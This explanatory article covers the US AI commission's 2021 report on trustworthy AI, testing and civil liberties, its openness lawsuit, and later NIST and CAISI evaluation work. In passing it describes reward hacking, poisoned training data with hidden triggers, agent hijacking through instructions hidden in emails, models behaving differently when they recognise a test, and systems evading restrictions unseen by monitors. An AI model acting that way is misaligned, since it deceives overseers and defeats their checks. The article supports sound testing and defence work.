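# The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence on trustworthy AI, testing and civil liberties

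## The commission and its two chapters on trust and rights

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary advisory body of the US government. Congress created it in August 2018 to recommend how the country should develop artificial intelligence (AI) for defense and national security, and the commission delivered its final report on 1 March 2021. Most of the report's 16 chapters deal with military and intelligence uses of AI or with technological competition, mainly with China. Chapter 7 covers how an agency can tell whether an AI system is reliable enough to use, and Chapter 8 covers how the government can use AI on people without violating their privacy and civil liberties.

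The commission's mandate came from Section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, one of the annual laws in which Congress sets military policy. NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report lists the subjects Congress told the commission to examine, including national competitiveness, research funding, workforce training, the risks of military use and "ethical concerns". Trust and rights were therefore a small part of the commission's original assignment.

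The secretaries of defense and commerce and the chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees appointed the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was the vice chair. A list of members kept by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy and open government, includes the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services and the head of AI at Google's cloud business. Several commissioners therefore held senior posts at companies that sell computing to the government they were advising. Others came from universities and research institutes or had held public office.

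Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft's research labs, chaired the work on ethics and responsible AI. Three other commissioners joined him, according to *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021). Jason Matheny directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had been an assistant director of national intelligence. Mignon Clyburn was a former member of the Federal Communications Commission, and José-Marie Griffiths was the president of Dakota State University. All 15 commissioners approved the final report, including the chapters that grew out of this group's work.

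### The lawsuit over the commission's openness

The commission met in private for more than a year. EPIC requested records from the Department of Defense in February 2019 and from the commission in September, then sued both later that month. By EPIC's count, the commission had by then held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, without publishing a notice, agenda or minutes for any meeting.

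Two open-government laws were at issue. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records that an agency already holds. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public and publish their papers. The government argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so did not have to release its records. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Judge Trevor McFadden of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument because Congress had set up the commission as an establishment in the executive branch, and the Freedom of Information Act covers such establishments. McFadden also pointed out that the same defense act had created a separate commission on cyberspace and expressly exempted it, which showed that Congress knew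 how to write an exemption but had not written one for the AI commission.

The government then used the ruling to argue that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, and its meetings could stay closed. McFadden rejected this as well, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), because a body can both hand over old records on request and announce its future meetings. The government also relied on an exception for committees whose members are all full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden found that commissioners who had day jobs, met every other month and served on a temporary body were neither permanent nor part-time in that sense. The ruling of 1 June 2020 entitled EPIC to orders that the commission give notice of its meetings, open them and make its records available.

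The commission then held its first public meeting on 20 July, as EPIC reported in *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). The two sides settled a year later, and the commission ended in October 2021.

The commissioners told this history differently. In the preface, they described NSCAI as committed to transparency and cited five public plenary sessions with about 15 hours of deliberation, more than 2,500 pages released in answer to records requests, and more than 700 pages of draft material posted for comment. EPIC's account does not contradict these figures. But the commissioners said they held the public sessions "as a Federal Advisory Committee" and left out that government lawyers had fought that status until a judge imposed it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (2021), which advises governments on AI policy, raised the lawsuit in a letter to Schmidt and Work dated 26 February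 2021. It credited the commission with substantial work but complained that the public had had too few chances to comment. The final report came out three days later, so the commission had little time to act on the letter.

### From principles to engineering practice

The first of the commission's main texts on trust is the Key Considerations, a set of recommended practices. The shorter edition, NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is dated 22 July 2020, two days after the first public meeting, so the commission must have drafted most of it in closed session. Horvitz and colleagues report, however, that they consulted academics, civil society groups, companies and federal agencies.

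They wrote it because there were already plenty of principles. Forty-two countries had adopted a common set in 2019 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the Department of Defense had adopted its own in early 2020. One of the department's principles commits it to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", but an engineer can agree with that and still not know what to build differently.

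NSCAI asked agencies to treat the choice of a system's cutoff score as a value judgment and to document how they made it. For example, a system might score service members by how likely they are to become medically unfit for duty and flag everyone above a cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more of the people who are at risk but also flags more people who are fine. A higher cutoff does the reverse. Whoever sets the cutoff is deciding which mistake is worse, usually without calling that an ethical decision.

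The practices fall into five categories:

- **Aligning systems and uses with American values and the rule of law**, which includes the documentation of trade-offs like the one above and limits on outcomes that a system must never produce.
- **Engineering practices**, such as keeping records of training data and employing "red teams" who try to make a system fail.
- **System performance**, meaning how agencies test a system and measure what it does.
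- **Human-AI interaction and teaming**, on how to divide work between people and machines.
- **Accountability and governance**, on who answers for a system and how others can check it.

Each category has an overview, a current problem in a national security agency, a list of practices to adopt now, and the research still needed where no good practice exists. The engineering category, for example, covers failures that ordinary software does not have. In "reward hacking", a system satisfies the goal its designers wrote down in a way they never intended. In a "distributional shift", a system that passed its tests in one environment cannot adapt when it encounters a different one. The category also covers deliberate attacks, such as planting false examples in the training data.

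The commission addressed the practices to at least seven departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense, the intelligence community, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. It wanted them to apply to products an agency buys as well as systems it builds. "Fielding" in the title covers the whole period of use, including monitoring and maintenance. Horvitz and colleagues call the practices "a floor, rather than a ceiling". They were voluntary because the commission could only make recommendations, and it deliberately left agencies room to write their own policies.

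The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reviewed the Key Considerations in *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021). It praised their attention to practice, noting that the OECD's online collection held more than 100 documents of overlapping principles, most of them short on concrete detail. But it found the Key Considerations too general in places and asked for named officials in each agency, measurable outcomes for every practice, case studies of where a technique had failed, and plainer definitions of words like "reliable" and "robust". An agency without a measurable outcome cannot show that it has followed a practice, so a gap remained between principle and engineering, though it had narrowed.

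The commission published a draft of its full report in January 2021 and the final version in March. The final report includes the Key Considerations as an appendix. The Blueprints for Action accompany its chapters, turning the recommendations into steps for named agencies and including draft laws and executive orders. Horvitz and three colleagues published an updated version of the Key Considerations later that year.

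### Justified confidence

Chapter 7 opens with the claim that agencies must develop and field AI systems with "justified confidence". According to a note in NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the term comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international standard for systems and software. The standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and adds that greater dependence on a system requires stronger grounds. Confidence in this sense depends on evidence, which an operator may lack even when they feel sure of a system.

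The commission argues for trustworthy AI on practical grounds. If AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, or behave unpredictably in ways that do serious harm, then leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them, Congress will not pay for them and the public will not support them. On this view, adoption stalls without careful testing, which mattered to commissioners whose main message was urgency. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) borrows the motto "be quick, but don't hurry" from the basketball coach John Wooden.

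The argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that people notice when a system does not deserve trust and stop using it. In the same chapter, NSCAI warned that people over-trust machines as well as under-trust them. Where operators over-trust a bad system, it can spread for a long time before anyone loses confidence in it. This makes evidence more necessary, but agencies cannot count on reluctant users to demand it.

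No system works perfectly under all conditions, so someone has to decide when the evidence is sufficient. The commission asked, "In the given circumstance, how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" In the draft, it gave the example of a commander in combat, who may reasonably use a system that offers an immediate military advantage while knowing that it might fail. In other cases, a reasonable commander might want the highest assurance of reliability before fielding a system when lives are at risk. Lives may well be at risk in both situations, but they differ in how much is lost by going without the system. The commission also warned in the draft that delay would leave a later generation to face modern adversaries with outdated tools. It gave no formula for weighing the risk of failure against the risk of delay. The decision stays with the people who use the system, and the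 commission's recommendations are meant to give them a basis for it.

Chapter 7 sorts those recommendations into five issue areas:

- **Robust and reliable AI:** agencies should fund research on security and robustness, and design systems so that the failure of one part does limited damage.
- **Human-AI interaction and teaming:** national security laboratories should study how people and machines work together, and agencies should spell out what the humans are there to do.
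- **Testing and evaluation, verification and validation:** the government needs new methods and common measures, because those it uses for older systems cannot show that an AI system will perform as intended.
- **Leadership:** every department or agency critical to national security, and each branch of the armed services, should have a full-time senior official for responsible AI.
- **Accountability and governance:** agencies should monitor systems in use, audit them, and give staff and affected people a way to complain.

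The third area is testing and evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testing and evaluation means running a system and interpreting how it behaves. Verification checks the system against its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. A system can pass one and fail the other. For example, a vehicle detector may meet a specification of 95% accuracy on daytime photographs but still be useless to a unit that works at night.

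Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) seldom produces conclusive evidence about AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and voluntary technical standards, notes in an outline for a standard on AI testing that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is generally infeasible for large models. Test results will often show tendencies or likelihoods instead. Such results suit the idea of justified confidence, which comes in degrees, but they give the commander a probability where an older weapon might have come with a firm guarantee. The commission wanted the Department of Defense to test continuously, from writing requirements through to maintenance, and NIST to supply the common measures.

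### The aim of Chapter 8

A system can work as intended and still wrong the people it is used on. Software that combines a person's location, web browsing and bank transactions into one profile may be most intrusive when it is most accurate. In NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values*, the summary of Chapter 8, the commissioners sought to let intelligence, homeland security and law enforcement agencies keep using AI while ensuring that the use is "effective, legitimate, and lawful". Public trust, they wrote, will depend on "justified assurance" that agencies respect privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. Chapter 7 uses similar wording, but assurance about rights requires a different kind of evidence, because accuracy figures cannot show whether a search was lawful. The commissioners declined to draw "all of the lines" around what agencies may do, and recommended more transparency, stronger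 oversight and better ways for people to challenge a decision.

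## Testing an AI system before and after it is fielded

Engineers can predict fairly well how a new bridge will behave before anyone builds it, but they have no comparable theory for most AI systems. As Horvitz and colleagues point out, developers mostly learn what a system can do by trying it. Much of the evidence for justified confidence therefore has to come from tests. Chapter 7 and the Key Considerations describe testing that begins before anyone writes code and continues for as long as the system is in use. Suppose, for example, that an army wants software to find military trucks in drone images and report them to the staff who choose targets.

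### Requirements and records

The army first has to write down what the software must do and what it must never do. "Find military trucks" is too vague to test. A testable requirement would be "Find 90% of the trucks visible in daylight, and label no more than one civilian vehicle in a thousand as military." Horvitz and colleagues want agencies to set such figures by considering how a unit would use the system, what each kind of failure would lead to, and how well the best current method, which may be a human analyst, performs. If the requirements look unattainable, the agency may need to reconsider whether AI suits the task.

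A badly chosen requirement is hard to spot in test results because the system can still pass. The problem appears later, when a unit finds that software with good scores doesn't help it. AI makes requirements harder to write because a system's behavior can change as it takes in more data. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, calls knowing what to test against a "fundamental and persistent challenge".

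The developers also keep a file that records where the training and test data came from, how people labeled the data, the system's intended uses, which other systems the software depends on, and when it must be tested again. NSCAI suggested exploring a label that states the narrow task for which developers designed and tested a system. It is hard to decide how broadly to state the intended use. A narrow statement such as "desert, daylight" is easy to defend but rules out many missions, while a broad one such as "all terrain" requires far more testing. A missing file causes no visible problem until a second unit borrows the software for use in a snowy forest and cannot find out that nobody tested it there.

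### The parts, the whole and the operators

Testers then run the detector by itself on images that resemble those it will process in the field. They count the trucks it misses and the civilian vehicles it wrongly flags, and vary the images in realistic ways to see how quickly its accuracy falls. They have to choose which conditions to include and how finely to break down the results, because a good average can hide conditions in which the detector fails. If one truck in twenty is under camouflage netting, a detector that misses all the netted trucks but finds all the rest still finds 95% of the trucks. The failure shows only if someone scores the netted trucks separately.

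The detector also has to work with the systems around it. Horvitz and colleagues describe a chain in which one program classifies objects, a second ranks them as targets and a third matches targets to weapons. The chain can fail even when each program passes its own tests, often because one program breaks an assumption that another relies on. For instance, the ranking program might treat a score of 0.9 as near certainty even though the detector gives that score to many buses. Replacing one program with a better one can make the chain worse.

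Testers cannot try every combination, so they have to test extreme inputs at the connections where a wrong assumption would do the most harm. They also need to trigger the safety mechanisms on purpose, since an untested backup may not work. Some combinations arise only in the field, such as a hasty link to an ally's system during an operation. For those, Horvitz and colleagues rely partly on monitoring.

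Next, testers measure how well the software and its operators perform as a team. People get into the habit of confirming a computer's answers without checking them, so a human reviewer may add much less safety than the designers assume. Testers can expose this by slipping known errors into the detector's output and counting how many the operators catch. Their choice of operators matters, because the developers' own staff will probably catch more errors than tired soldiers with a day's training. A person may also freeze when a machine unexpectedly hands over control, and the order in which a screen presents information can sway an intelligence analyst's conclusion. Horvitz and colleagues recommend that systems display their confidence levels and warn operators when conditions differ from those in training.

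### Stress tests and attacks

Stress tests are meant to expose failures that ordinary use would rarely produce. Some recreate harsh conditions that arise without an attacker, such as smoke or a damaged camera. In others, red teams imitate deliberate attackers. They might corrupt the training data, feed a sensor fake signals, or push a learning system into a state that benefits the attacker. Few people have these skills, so Horvitz and colleagues suggest that a military service or intelligence agency share its red team across several projects.

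A red team has to decide how much the imagined attacker knows. The National Academies committee found that existing research assumed attackers with unimpeded access to the model, which it thought unlikely for deployed Air Force systems. It also found that making a model more robust often lowers its ordinary performance, that defenses against known attacks do not stop new ones, and that the best available tests may miss a hidden trigger until an enemy uses it. If a red team fails to break the truck detector, the army learns that those attackers failed with those methods, but not how often the detector will fail.

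### What 300 clean trials prove

Someone must now decide whether to field the software. Suppose testers show the detector a marked ambulance in 300 independent trials, and it never labels one as a military truck. If the true failure rate were 1%, the detector would have a 99% chance of passing each trial but only about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99^300). A higher failure rate would make passing them all even less likely. The testers can therefore be 95% confident, in the usual statistical sense, that the rate is below 1%.

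After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound *p* on the failure rate satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly *p* = 3/*n* when *p* is small. A bound of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

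Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how the software is used. At that rate, it would make 100 mistakes over 10,000 ambulances. This might be tolerable if the software only suggests images for an analyst to study, but not if its output goes almost directly to a weapon. The official can also field the software with restrictions, such as using it only in daylight.

The bound is too optimistic unless the trials are independent. If the 300 images came from 30 flights, with ten nearly identical frames from each, the testers have closer to 30 trials and a bound of about 10%.

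The bound also holds only for the conditions of the tests. If 270 of the trials took place by day and 30 at night, the 1% bound applies to missions with the same mix. A unit that flies only at night can rely on just the 30 night trials, so even with no failures in them, its failure rate could be nearly 10%. The trials give no bound for a unit that flies in snow, because none of them took place in snow.

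An update to the model has a similar effect, because the 300 trials were run on the old version. The new version may score better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled. Testing it on the same 300 images helps, but if the developers tuned the update on those images, a clean result is weak evidence of how it will perform on new images. Some recent language models can also recognize a test and may behave differently during it.

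### Monitoring and retesting

Horvitz and colleagues ask agencies to set limits on acceptable performance and keep detailed records of the running system, so that staff notice when its performance drifts outside those limits. Performance may drift because conditions have changed, for example when an enemy repaints its trucks. In the chapter *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), which covers the Department of the Air Force (DAF), the National Academies committee called it "a certainty" that fielded models will encounter conditions missing from their training data.

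Monitoring is harder than testing because nobody in the field knows the correct answers. If the software misses a truck, staff will not know unless someone finds the truck by other means. They have to watch for indirect signs, such as operators overruling the software more often. The committee described how some self-driving car systems record the moments when the software and the driver disagree, which gives developers the most useful cases for retraining. Many commercial monitoring tools are designed for a fast, constant data link, which units near the front may not have. The committee expected that some units would have to retrain and retest models on the spot, in poor conditions.

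An agency has to choose how much to record, since monitoring uses bandwidth, computing power and storage. NSCAI also warned that extra sensors and instruments can give spies or saboteurs a new way into the system. The agency must also decide what should trigger a new test. Horvitz and colleagues list new settings, new kinds of task, and continued learning during use. They also want operators to get refresher training after an update, because the new model may make unfamiliar mistakes. Without such triggers, a failure is easy to miss, because the software is still the version officials approved and only the place or the task has changed.

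### What the commission asked for

The Department of Defense traditionally tests weapons in two stages. Developmental testing checks whether a weapon meets its technical specification. Operational testing checks whether typical users can accomplish a mission with it in realistic conditions. A weapon that fails the second stage goes back to the first. According to the National Academies, this process worked for most Air Force weapons for about 70 years but does not work for AI, because developers have to keep retraining the model and never hand over a finished product.

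In Chapter 7, NSCAI asked the department for four changes:

- a TEVV framework, and a culture to go with it, that makes testing continuous
- testing tools that are easier to get across the department
- new or updated "live, virtual, and constructive" test ranges, meaning real people with real equipment, real people at simulated controls, and simulations of both
- reform of the processes behind the requirements for design, development and testing

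Simulated ranges matter because few programs can afford the 3,000 flights in the arithmetic above, but many can afford to simulate them. The resulting bound applies to the simulation, so testers still need real flights to check that the simulation is faithful. The commission added the reform of requirements between the January draft and the final report. This was a good addition, because better tools do not help a tester who has to check a system against the wrong requirement.

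The commission wanted each agency and armed service to have a full-time responsible-AI lead, who would take charge of this work. In early 2021, only the Department of Defense had a dedicated lead. In other national security agencies, employees typically did the work part-time, as volunteers. Horvitz and colleagues describe a lead who belongs to the senior leadership team, runs training, shapes what the agency buys and oversees the use of the Key Considerations.

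### Whether existing procedures were enough

In Chapter 7 of the final report, the commissioners wrote that older methods of testing are not sufficient and that "an entirely new type of TEVV will be needed". But they also approved Chapter 4, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, in which they judged that the Defense Department could already make sure, with its existing procedures, that its AI-enabled and autonomous weapons would be safe and reliable. That judgment seems to make much of the new testing unnecessary.

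The two statements fit together if "procedures" means rules about who decides and when. Most of the evidence in Chapter 4 concerns such rules. The department reviews the legality of new weapons, and lawyers advise commanders on the use of force. Under Directive 3000.09, a policy from 2012, senior leaders must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before fielding, and the weapon needs further testing if its operating state is revised. Chapter 7 is about methods, specifically whether testers know how to produce the evidence those leaders should use to decide. Chapter 4 refers readers to Chapter 7 for ways to adapt testing.

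This reading does not fully justify the judgment in Chapter 4, which is about the result as well as the rules. Leaders who must approve a weapon twice can still approve a bad one both times if the tests cannot reveal its faults. Existing procedures could ensure reliable weapons only once the department had the testing methods that Chapter 7 asked for. The commissioners did not state that condition in the judgment itself. They then contrasted American procedures with those of Russia and China and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, so the unconditional wording made their case look stronger than it was.

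NSCAI's changes to Chapter 7 made it slightly easier to reconcile with Chapter 4. In the January draft, the commission asked the department to adopt a "sweeping package" of testing processes, methods and resources. In March, it asked the department to "tailor and develop" its policies and capabilities. But it kept the sentence about an entirely new type of TEVV in both versions.

### The record since 2021

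Two years after the commission's final report, the National Academies committee found that the Air Force and Space Force mostly tested AI with improvised methods. The projects it reviewed had largely followed sound commercial practice, but each had worked out its own process. Neither service had a standard, repeatable process or a standard way to measure how well people and AI systems worked together. Nobody below the secretary of the Air Force and the two service chiefs had the authority to fix these problems across the department. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this." The committee endorsed the commission's call for continuous testing and asked for a senior official to champion it. These findings are now more than three years old, and the department had adopted little AI at the time.

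The Department of Defense (DoD) was also slow to develop common rules for the whole department. In 2024, the DoD Inspector General found that the department's chief AI office was still developing AI strategy and policy and that effective governance required further action. In March 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, was still calling for "agile and iterative" testing (CNAS, 2025).

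The National Academies committee had expected the Pentagon's operational test office to issue AI guidance for all the services. The office oversees realistic testing independently of the programs that build weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, and to end its contractor support. The order applied to the testing of all weapons, not just AI, but it left fewer independent testers at a time when the commission's approach called for more testing, over a longer period, of systems that are harder to test.

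Congress made the clearest attempt to create a common framework in December 2025, in Section 1533 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026. The full text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of a database of AI laws and policies. Congress told the department to form a team under its chief AI officer and write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, documentation, testing procedures, security and compliance with ethical principles, and the team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. This is close to what the commission had asked for. The deadlines are:

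| Date | What the department must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Named organizations to lead on particular uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finished the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessed all major AI systems |

Only the first deadline had passed by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the department met it. Congress required a briefing to its defense committees within 30 days of each step but did not require a public report. Even if the framework is on schedule, it will come more than six years after the commission's final report.

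The definition of a "major" system also leaves a gap, because a system must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions, to qualify. A targeting tool with 200 operators would be exempt from the mandatory assessment, however dangerous its mistakes. Lawfare reported that Congress, in the same act, directed the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI.

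The chief AI officer, who must lead this work, no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary of defense, and some analysts feared that the change signaled less focus on AI (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The officer also oversees responsible AI for the whole department. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) reported that the office responsible for that oversight had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. The department reported 378 uses of AI that month. Three people cannot follow that many uses closely, so most of the checking must fall to the services and programs that want to field the systems. The commission's request has had a weak result even at the Department of Defense, the only agency that already had a dedicated lead in 2021.

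The staffing figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO noted that the department's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first. It recommended that the chief AI officer address the staffing problem and define roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the group that settles responsible-AI issues across the department. It also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar problems.

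Proposals from May 2026 in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would go further by creating a program for reporting and analyzing AI incidents, a directory of test sites that the department could use, and authority to open regional test hubs. Another section would order a revision of Directive 3000.09, the policy the commissioners relied on in Chapter 4. The revised policy would set requirements for testing, auditing and "rapid revalidation", and would cover both autonomous weapons and AI that only recommends the use of force.

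## NIST standards and how far the framework covers AI safety

In Chapter 7, NSCAI reported that agencies "lack common metrics" for judging whether AI systems will perform as intended. Without such metrics, two agencies can both test a system carefully and still be unable to compare their results. NSCAI asked NIST to provide and regularly update a set of standards, performance metrics and tools for models, data, training environments and predicted outcomes. NIST was to work with experts and users from industry, universities and government.

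The choice of metric can change which of two programs looks better. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military trucks. A program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. A second program that finds 90 of the trucks but wrongly flags 200 civilian vehicles is only 97.9% accurate, even though the first finds no trucks. A vendor selling the first program would quote accuracy. A common standard sets in advance what testers count, which data they use, and how they report uncertainty.

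NIST already tests face recognition by running companies' software on the same photographs and publishing the error rates. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute told the commission that agencies should create more public benchmarks of this kind. It also wanted each benchmark's assumptions and limits documented, so that a good score would not make users falsely confident.

NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated March 2022, found that nearly all the agencies that answered a questionnaire considered AI relevant to their work, but few were directly involved in writing AI standards. Some lacked the resources, and agencies' needs differed so much that coordination was difficult.

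### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, and it divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible and which policies apply.
- **Map:** describe the system's purpose and setting, and who could be harmed.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
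- **Manage:** decide which risks to act on, and act.

The NIST framework meets only part of the commission's request. It gives agencies a shared vocabulary and process but leaves each organization to choose its own metrics and risk tolerance, so two agencies can both follow it and produce results that can't be compared.

Congress ordered NIST's framework in the defense act for fiscal year 2021, which became law two months before the commission's final report came out, so the report did not prompt it. NIST's own plan for AI standards, written under an executive order in August 2019, had already called for research on building trustworthiness into standards.

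The commission's earlier advice might still have influenced the act. In March 2020, it proposed an expert body, convened under NIST and the National Science Foundation, to brief national security and intelligence agencies on AI ethics. This proposal was very different from a risk framework, and the evidence that the commission influenced the framework is weak. If the proposal had any effect on the act, it more likely influenced the creation of the National AI Advisory Committee, which the same act established. The committee's duties include considering whether the government's AI program deals adequately with ethical and safety issues.

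NIST is now revising the framework. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the new version as still to come. The commission had named unwanted bias as a hazard, so it matters a great deal whether the revision keeps the guidance on measuring bias.

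### Testing standards and evaluations

Two units do most of NIST's work on AI testing. The Information Technology Laboratory works on standards and measurement, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates advanced models. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration gave it its present mission in 2025 and had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by October 2026.

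By March 2026, five years after the commission requested a common testing (TEVV) standard, NIST had released only an outline of it, along with an outline of a standard for documenting models and datasets. NIST still had to write full drafts and submit them to the organizations that issue standards. CAISI had made more progress on guidance, including draft guidelines for making automated evaluations valid and reproducible.

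CAISI has also developed new ways to measure security. In "agent hijacking", an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. To test for this, CAISI built an imitation office suite with thousands of realistic files. It also built an automated red team that searches for attacks, improves the promising ones, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model, which makes it possible to compare models. CAISI found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt.

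In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that grades AI models on data reserved for the purpose, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The platform's first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026) in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*.

A chemistry benchmark called DualChem, which Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI, followed in October. It has 600 questions whose answers could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the roughly 30 leading models Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question was dual-use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit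 low, but found no such pattern.

Scale withholds the DualChem data because models can learn the answers to widely distributed tests. The same risk limits how open a common metric can be. NIST can publish the method and the scores, but if it also publishes the questions, later scores may reflect memorized answers.

DualChem also measures something different from what the commission requested. NSCAI wanted to know whether a system would perform as intended when an agency used it. Much of CAISI's national security work instead examines how a model could help someone with cyberattacks, chemistry or biology. An agency needs both kinds of evidence, since a model that gives no help with weapons may still be useless for reading drone images.

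### CAISI's resources and independence

IFP, a think tank that favors a larger CAISI, estimated what the center would need to carry out the tasks in the AI Action Plan. It interviewed people at evaluation organizations and compared staffing at similar institutions, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

| CAISI's funding and estimated needs | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal year 2026 | 10 |
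| Total available in fiscal year 2026, including part of a loan | about 15 |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the tasks | 26 |
| Administration's request for fiscal year 2027 | 27 |
| IFP's estimate for all the tasks | 84 |

IFP's full estimate includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, the part closest to the commission's request, which is more than CAISI's entire 2026 funding. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the $10 million appropriation would pay for about 28 such employees, with nothing left for computing. Comparing IFP's estimate with CAISI's funding somewhat overstates the shortage, because the Information Technology Laboratory has a much larger budget and does part of the standards work.

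CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would alter or mute the center's findings as a result, while others thought the arrangement might bring it more influence and money.

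Agencies could still use unpublished results, but outsiders could not check them. CAISI runs its own evaluations, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far when it argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. But when CAISI does not publish its evaluations, the public has to rely more on the companies' evidence.

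Congress has considered giving the center a firmer legal basis. In February 2026, four U.S. senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), under which CAISI would catalog existing metrics, test whether they work, and help agencies run their own evaluations. The standards would be voluntary, and the bill would add no enforcement powers. The proposed catalog suggests that little had been settled since the commission complained about missing metrics. In June, a House committee advanced a separate bill to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

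### The hazards the commission covered

Better metrics help only with the hazards that someone has thought to measure. The commission named five main ones in Chapter 7 and the Key Considerations:

| Hazard | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Brittleness near the limits of a system's competence | Research on robustness, stress tests, a label stating the narrow task, and designs that limit the damage from a failure |
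| Deliberate attack | Research on security, components that check the data they receive and pass on, and protection for the monitoring equipment |
| Unwanted bias | Risk assessments by experts from several fields, and better documentation |
| Behavior that changes during use | Continuous testing, monitoring, and new tests when the setting changes |
| Over-trust by operators | Research on human-AI teams, clear roles for people, and regular training |

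Engineers can already use some of these remedies, such as components that reject corrupted data and designs that limit damage even from unpredictable failures. Others are mainly requests for research, since NSCAI conceded that there was "less science" about how AI systems fail.

### What it treated thinly

The commission's remedies fit general-purpose models poorly. An agency can label a truck detector with the narrow task its developers tested it for, but a language model that drafts reports, writes code and searches databases has no narrow task. Although the agency can label and test each use separately, its staff may invent new uses faster than testers can examine them.

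Systems that pursue unintended goals also received little attention. Horvitz and colleagues discussed reward hacking, but the summary of Chapter 7 does not list it among the challenges. The remedies for brittleness do not transfer easily to this problem. Monitoring can detect a brittle system's errors, but it may miss a system that gets around a restriction while performing very well on every measure being tracked.

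The gap is widest for severe accidents. In its January 2021 draft, the commission wanted system designs to limit the "worst-case consequences" of failure, but in the final text it wrote only "consequences". The broader word still includes the worst cases, but the commission no longer asks designers to give them special attention.

Ordinary error rates are a poor guide to such cases. If a system has a 1% chance of harming one person each time it is used, the expected harm is 0.01 people per use. A one-in-100,000 chance of harming 100,000 people gives an expected harm of one person per use, which is a hundred times greater even though the failure is a thousand times rarer. Testers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000. They therefore have to look for catastrophic failures deliberately,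 by working backward from the disaster to what could cause it.

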